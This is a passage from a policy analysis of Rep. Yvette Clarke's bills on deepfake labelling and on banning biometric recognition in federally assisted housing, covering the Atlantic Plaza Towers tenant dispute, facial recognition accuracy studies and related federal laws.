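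A watermark is a signal inside the picture or sound, while provenance data is usually a record attached or linked to the file. Such a record can tell a viewer much more about how someone made the file, but it may disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads a copy. The 2023 wording allows for both. The platform duties seem to have been new in 2023, as Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2023) said when it announced the bill. The 2023 version also dropped a useful waiver of court fees for people suing a recording mainly to restore their reputation.

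That announcement described the original bill as a way for victims of deepfake pornography to seek justice. In a 2019 statement, Clarke had instead emphasized preventing election interference by "both foreign and domestic players" (quoted in Brooklyn Eagle, 2019). The original bill dealt with both problems, so the announcement makes it sound narrower than it was.

All three versions went to the House Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security committees, and none left committee. BillTrack50 lists no progress on the 2021 bill after October of that year. The 2023 bill stopped at a subcommittee on emergency management and technology, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), and lapsed in January 2025. Its only cosponsor was Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat. The bill's broad design may have hurt it, since three committees had a claim to review it.

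### Will labels work?

People who make malicious fakes won't label them. EFF raised this problem in 2019 and thought trolls outside the United States would be especially unlikely to comply. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, agreed that the bill probably wouldn't stop harmful deepfakes, because their makers are hard to find. To address this, the bill also puts duties on toolmakers, but a forger can switch the labels off or use free software.

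Lipkowitz still thought the bill was worth having, because well-meaning makers would know the rules and victims would have a remedy in the rare cases where someone identified the culprit. Clarke went further, telling ABC News in 2023 that the bill would "establish a baseline so we can discern who is intending to harm us". That baseline could help a prosecutor who already knows that a recording is fake, since a missing label would be some evidence of bad intent. It would help viewers much less, because genuine recordings have no labels either, and people used to seeing labels might trust an unlabelled fake more.

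Requiring makers to add words to their own work is also compelled speech, which can violate the First Amendment. EFF worried that creators might avoid parody because the 2019 bill did not specify who had to prove that a work was parody. It gave the example of a video by Canny AI, an Israeli startup, in which a fake Mark Zuckerberg bragged about abusing stolen data. EFF argued that satire like this works through a moment of confusion, which a caption along the bottom would probably spoil.

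EFF also objected to criminal penalties without proof of harm, including for an intent to "humiliate", a term the bill did not define. This criticism applies less to the later texts, which limit the humiliation offence to sexual imagery and require a credible threat in election cases. But the civil penalty has neither limit, and the prospect of losing $150,000 could deter a comedian.

The bill offers creators some protection. They could ask the Attorney General whether a planned work needed labels and get an answer within 30 days. The Attorney General could not take action against anyone who relied on that answer in good faith. Creators could also seek a waiver if the rules would impede speech that the First Amendment protects. This process might suit a film studio, but 30 days is a long wait for a comedian joking about the week's news, and one mocking the president would have to consult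 an Attorney General whom the president appointed. The Attorney General's answer also wouldn't stop the person shown in the work from suing.

Marks are also easy to remove, as Lipkowitz noted. The bill punishes people who strip labels as severely as those who never add them, with prison in the same four situations and the same maximum civil penalty. It doesn't punish people who merely pass a fake on. Lipkowitz liked this limit because it avoids difficult questions about how much to blame people who share a fake, but it means that an unlabeled copy could spread widely after one person removed the label.

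Detectors would have to catch those copies, and even a good detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 1,000 are deepfakes, and its detector is right 99% of the time about both real and fake videos. It would catch 990 fakes and wrongly flag 9,990 genuine videos, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false. A platform that labelled every flagged video would regularly mislead its users. The bill's detection duty therefore makes more sense as a first step before human review, which would be expensive for a small site.

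### The narrower law that passed

States were trying more limited approaches in 2019. According to Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019), Virginia had extended its ban on sharing nude images without permission to cover digitally altered ones, and bills in Texas and California targeted election deepfakes within 30 or 60 days of a vote.

Congress eventually took an approach closer to Virginia's. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It covers both real and AI-generated images. Its lead sponsors were Republicans, while all the listed sponsors of Clarke's three bills were Democrats. The Congressional Record's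 *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025) shows that the House considered the act under a fast procedure requiring a two-thirds majority.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is better designed for sexual deepfakes than Clarke's bill. Under Clarke's bill, a maker could comply by labeling the image, although other laws might still forbid it. A label does little to help someone whose face appears in pornography, who would usually rather have the image removed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove an image after the victim reports it, so it works even when nobody can find the maker, and platforms don't need a detector.

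But the law does not cover the fake bribe recording. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reported that there was still no federal law against political deepfakes. Clarke's bill would also have let victims sue. Congress is considering that right separately, for victims of sexual deepfakes, in the DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 but had stalled in the House by November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

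Clarke does not appear to have reintroduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in the 119th Congress. The Congressional Record's *Clarke, Yvette D. (a Representative from New York)* lists no deepfake bill that she introduced from January to late May 2026. Steptoe's selective August list of consumer bills includes two other AI bills with Clarke as a lead sponsor, but not this one. A version from 2025 or late 2026 might not appear on either list, though a new bill would probably have attracted some notice.

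Congresswoman Yvette Clarke has kept working on part of the problem. On 15 October 2026, her office (2026) announced that she had reintroduced the REAL Political Ads Act, on transparency in AI-generated political advertising. Another House bill that year, Joseph Morelle's AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require a clear notice on certain election communications with substantial AI-generated content. Labelling rules are easier to enforce against campaigns, which usually have a public name and address, than against people who post fake recordings anonymously and for free.

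## The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act

Clarke introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act on 25 July 2019, while tenants in Brooklyn were fighting their landlord's plan to put facial recognition at their front doors. The bill would ban landlords in federally assisted housing from using biometric recognition, which identifies people by traits such as the face, fingerprints, voice or gait. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, by contrast, would require assessments. The latest version of the housing bill would ban only certain uses of biometric recognition.

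### Atlantic Plaza Towers

Atlantic Plaza Towers is a privately owned, rent-regulated complex of 718 apartments in Brownsville. In July 2018 its landlord, Robert Nelson, asked New York State's housing agency for permission to install a facial recognition entry system called StoneLock. The agency had never received such a request, according to Gothamist's *Congress To Consider Bill Banning Facial Recognition From Public Housing* (2019).

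The tenants heard about the plan from the agency that autumn, not from Nelson. On 1 May 2019 more than 130 of them filed a legal opposition, which their lawyers described in Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application* (2019). About 90% of the tenants were people of color and 80% were women, and they feared the system would misread their faces and lock them out. They also objected to giving Nelson control of their biometric data. Nelson said his only goal was security, but the buildings already had a guard, key fobs and round-the-clock cameras. The tenants suspected he wanted to attract richer residents.

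Tenants already had complaints about the building's cameras, which did not use facial recognition. The building manager had slipped photographs under tenants' doors that showed them taking out the garbage or talking to neighbors about the application. According to Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*, some tenants who had gathered in the lobby received color print-outs marked with their apartment numbers and letters warning of fines for loitering.

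In November 2019 Nelson made an unexpected appearance at a tenants' meeting and said he was dropping the plan. The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019) reported the decision on 22 November. Nelson withdrew his application, so the state never ruled on it. Fabian Rogers, one of the tenants who led the protest, told Gothamist that the decision was a "great half step". He had reason to be cautious, since a landlord in Queens had applied to offer facial recognition as an option, and New York City had announced a similar system for 154 new apartments in the Bronx.

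### Nkonde's essay

Nkonde attended a forum at the complex in mid-November 2019, perhaps the same meeting, though she doesn't mention Nelson's appearance. She wrote about the dispute in *Automated Anti-Blackness* (Nkonde, 2020), an essay for a Harvard Kennedy School journal. The title is her term for racism that people tend to overlook because it comes from data-driven systems, which they assume are objective. She compared Nelson's plan with a 1713 New York law that made enslaved people over 14 carry lanterns at night so that white people could see them.

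That comparison is about surveillance and would hold even if the software never made a mistake, but most of her evidence is about mistakes. She cited a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men and about 35% of the time for darker-skinned women. She also cited an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test from the same year, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. People of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress, so a member of color was about two and a half times as likely as a white member to be falsely matched.

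Nkonde partly blamed the makeup of the teams that build the software. In an audit of AI research teams, she had found one Black member at Google and none at Facebook. But she didn't think collecting more images of Black faces was enough, and she condemned a Google contractor for offering homeless Black men in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces.

Nkonde recommended a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public housing, during which independent investigators would examine its past use. She also wanted impact assessments, a permanent ban on any system found to discriminate, and a team of technologists at the New York City Housing Authority. These ideas are sensible for public housing, but they would not have stopped Nelson because, as she notes, Atlantic Plaza Towers isn't public housing. The broader privacy law she called for, covering all biometric data in public life,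 might have done more.

### What the 2025 text bans

The U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (2025) applies to anyone with the legal right to lease a covered home, including private landlords, cooperatives, public housing agencies and federal agencies. It covers ten housing programs. Two are public housing and Section 8, which subsidizes rents. Six serve older people, people with disabilities, people with AIDS, homeless people, Native Americans and Native Hawaiians. The last two, the HOME program and the Housing Trust Fund, support affordable housing more generally. A landlord whose only federal help is mortgage insurance is exempt.

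The bill names three kinds of technology:

- Facial recognition, including software that logs features of the face, head or body to infer someone's emotions, associations, activities or location.
- Physical biometric recognition, which uses DNA, fingerprints, palmprints, irises or retinas.
- Remote biometric recognition, which uses gait, voice or other fixed traits that a device can pick up from a distance.

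Starting one year after enactment, owners could not use these technologies for surveillance anywhere in the building or on its grounds, or authorize others to do so. Owners also could not use the technologies in any way that harmed a tenant's ability to "fairly access affordable housing that is free from bias and discrimination".

The bill doesn't define surveillance, which could matter in a case like Nelson's. A landlord might argue that a face scanner only controls entry, as a key does. Tenants could reply that a system is surveillance if it records who comes home and when. The tenants seem to have the better argument if the scanner keeps a log, but a court might have to settle it.

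The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) would have a year to publish a report on known uses of the technology over the previous five years. The report would cover why owners installed it, how it affected tenants, who lived in the buildings and what wider use might do to privacy and civil rights. The ban would also take effect after a year, so Congress might get the report too late to adjust the ban first.

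The bill contains no penalty, enforcement procedure or private right of action. HUD might be able to act through its funding agreements with owners, and a tenant who could prove discrimination might sue under existing fair housing law, but the bill does not expand either option.

The U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019), a redraft dated 2 October that year, was stronger than the later bills. It required HUD to respond to complaints and take appropriate action against owners who broke the rules. It also required owners to delete the biometric data they had already collected and tell residents what they had collected. The 2021, 2023 and 2025 bills contain none of these requirements.

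The first bans were also broader. The official summary in ProPublica's *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* (2019) describes a ban on any use of the technology by owners, and the U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2021* (2021) had one too. The U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2023* (2023) narrowed the ban to surveillance and harmful uses but extended it from four housing programs to ten. The 2021 text would have prohibited a landlord from offering an optional fingerprint lock that worked equally well for everyone, while the current text probably would not.

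### Would the bill have covered Atlantic Plaza Towers?

In *Reps. Pressley, Clarke & Tlaib Announce Bill Banning Facial Recognition* (2019), Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office called the tenants' protest the catalyst for the bill and placed the complex in Clarke's district, though Gothamist put it just outside. More importantly, the original bill probably would not have protected these tenants.

Rent regulation in New York is a state matter, so it doesn't make a building federally assisted. But Nkonde reported that some tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers received Section 8 assistance. Its two main forms are project-based assistance, which is tied to a building, and vouchers, which belong to tenants and can be used with private landlords. The 2019 and 2021 bills covered only project-based assistance. These tenants may well have had vouchers, since accounts of the dispute describe the complex as rent-regulated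 rather than subsidized. If so, the 2019 bill would not have stopped Nelson.

The 2023 text dropped the words "project-based", so the bill now covers any home rented with Section 8 assistance. It also applies to the entire building containing such a home. One voucher holder would therefore be enough to protect everyone using the same entrance, and the current bill probably would have covered Atlantic Plaza Towers. The bill would also give landlords who want facial recognition a reason to turn away voucher holders, at least where state law allows it.

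A New York bill from State Senator Brad Hoylman and Assemblywoman Latrice Walker suited the dispute better because it would have stopped all residential landlords in the state from using facial recognition, whether or not they received federal money.

### How accurate is facial recognition?

Clarke has argued since 2019 that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of color. There was good evidence of bias at the time, but the tests that Nkonde cited did not measure how well door scanners work. They involved guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying them, and searching a database of mugshots, which is closer to police work. A door scanner compares a face with those of approved residents. It can wrongly turn away a resident or admit a stranger, and these errors need separate tests.

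In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition, published results for 189 algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. A false match at a door lets in a stranger, so this result bears more on security than on the tenants' fear of being locked out. In NIST's later tests the best products have become much more accurate, but results still differ a lot between products. Clarke said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) that the technology "remains too inaccurate and too defective" to trust, a description that fits some systems better than others.

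Small error rates matter in a large housing complex. Suppose 1,500 people live in one and each comes home twice a day. A scanner that wrongly rejected 1% of their attempts to enter would cause 30 lockouts a day. At 0.1% it would cause three, which might be tolerable with a guard at the desk, but less so if the same elderly woman were repeatedly locked out.

Facial recognition mistakes are more dangerous when the police are involved. In *POGO Endorses No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act*, Brian wrote for a government watchdog group that tenants should not have to fear a program misidentifying them to the police on their way home. The letter cited police trials in which over 90% of matches from live cameras were false. Few of the people scanned are on a watchlist, so false alarms can outnumber real matches even if the software gets a much smaller share of faces wrong. But a false alarm can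 still lead to an arrest. In the 2023 announcement from Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office, the bill's cosponsor Rashida Tlaib said that the people falsely arrested in Detroit included a Black woman who was eight months pregnant.

### Surveillance and security

More accurate software weakens the accuracy argument but strengthens the surveillance argument. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, someone had to identify people in the camera footage and write down their apartment numbers. Accurate facial recognition could do this automatically for every tenant and regular visitor. A landlord could use that record to find grounds for evicting rent-regulated tenants. Gothamist noted that one security company had already pitched its cameras to landlords as a way to catch illegal subletting.

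Equal accuracy wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Statement of Bertram Lee* cites research showing that Black men are overrepresented in police mugshot databases. If a landlord checked visitors against such a database, the system would flag Black men more often even if it identified them as accurately as anyone else.

Clarke has treated the ban as provisional. She said in 2019, and again in a 2021 statement (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2021), that a conversation about biometrics in public housing could come after the bias and privacy problems were dealt with. In the same statement, Tlaib said the technology "has no place in public housing". The bill is closer to Tlaib's view because it has no expiry date and no accuracy standard that would lift the ban.

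The main case against the bill came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. In *Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Public Housing Would Be Misguided* (2019), ITIF vice president Daniel Castro argued that facial recognition saves tenants from losing keys and landlords from changing locks, and that it could warn residents if a known stalker or abuser tried to get in. He thought poor tenants should have the same technology as everyone else. Lofchie, in *House Financial Services Committee Considers Testimony on "Big Data" Bills*, similarly asked whether the bill protected tenants or denied them a tool available to others.

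The stalker example is Castro's best, because a key fob can't recognize someone who slips in behind a resident. But a facial recognition system would have to scan everyone at the door to find one dangerous person. That is surveillance in the ordinary sense, so the current bill would probably forbid it. A narrow exception for a tenant who asked to be alerted might be worth considering.

Castro's point about equal access is weaker. A homeowner who buys a facial recognition doorbell can turn it off, while a tenant has to accept what the landlord installs or move, and people in subsidized housing often can't afford to move. Clarke replied that public housing tenants should not be a "guinea pig" for the technology. NLIHC's *Representatives Clarke (D-NY), Pressley (D-MA), and Tlaib Introduce Bill* (2025), from a housing coalition that endorsed the latest version of the bill, said the technology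 "may offer enhanced security" but put more weight on misidentification, privacy and discrimination.

The bill would not restrict ordinary cameras, so a landlord could still use them to photograph tenants and send them the pictures. It would restrict owners but not the police. In 2019 Tlaib worried about Project Green Light, a Detroit police program that used facial recognition at some HUD-funded properties. Under the bill, an owner could no longer authorize that use on the property, but the police could still point a camera at the entrance from the street.

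### Four versions and HUD's own rules

Clarke has introduced the bill in four successive Congresses, and Cory Booker introduced a companion bill in the Senate in 2019.

| Congress | Bill | Housing programs | Uses banned | Cosponsors | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2020) | H.R. 4008 | 4 | All | 10 | House Financial Services |
| 116th | S. 2689 | 4 | All | 1 | Senate Banking |
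| 117th (2021–2022) | H.R. 4360 | 4 | All | 5 | House Financial Services |
| 118th (2023–2024) | H.R. 5358 | 10 | Surveillance and harmful uses | 3 | House Financial Services |
| 119th (2025–2026) | H.R. 3060 | 10 | Surveillance and harmful uses | 4 | House Financial Services |

All the House cosponsors were Democrats. The first version got the furthest. The House Financial Services Committee considered it alongside two bills on financial data, but Lofchie's account of the testimony covers only the financial bills, which suggests housing was not the main interest. The later versions seem to have stopped at referral. GovInfo (2025) listed no action on H.R. 3060 after its referral on 29 April 2025, apart from two more cosponsors, and there is no sign of movement since. It will lapse with the current Congress.

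In 2023, HUD took a much smaller step on its own by barring housing agencies from spending its emergency safety and security grants on facial recognition. Agencies could still buy the technology with other money, and the restriction did not apply to private landlords like Nelson.
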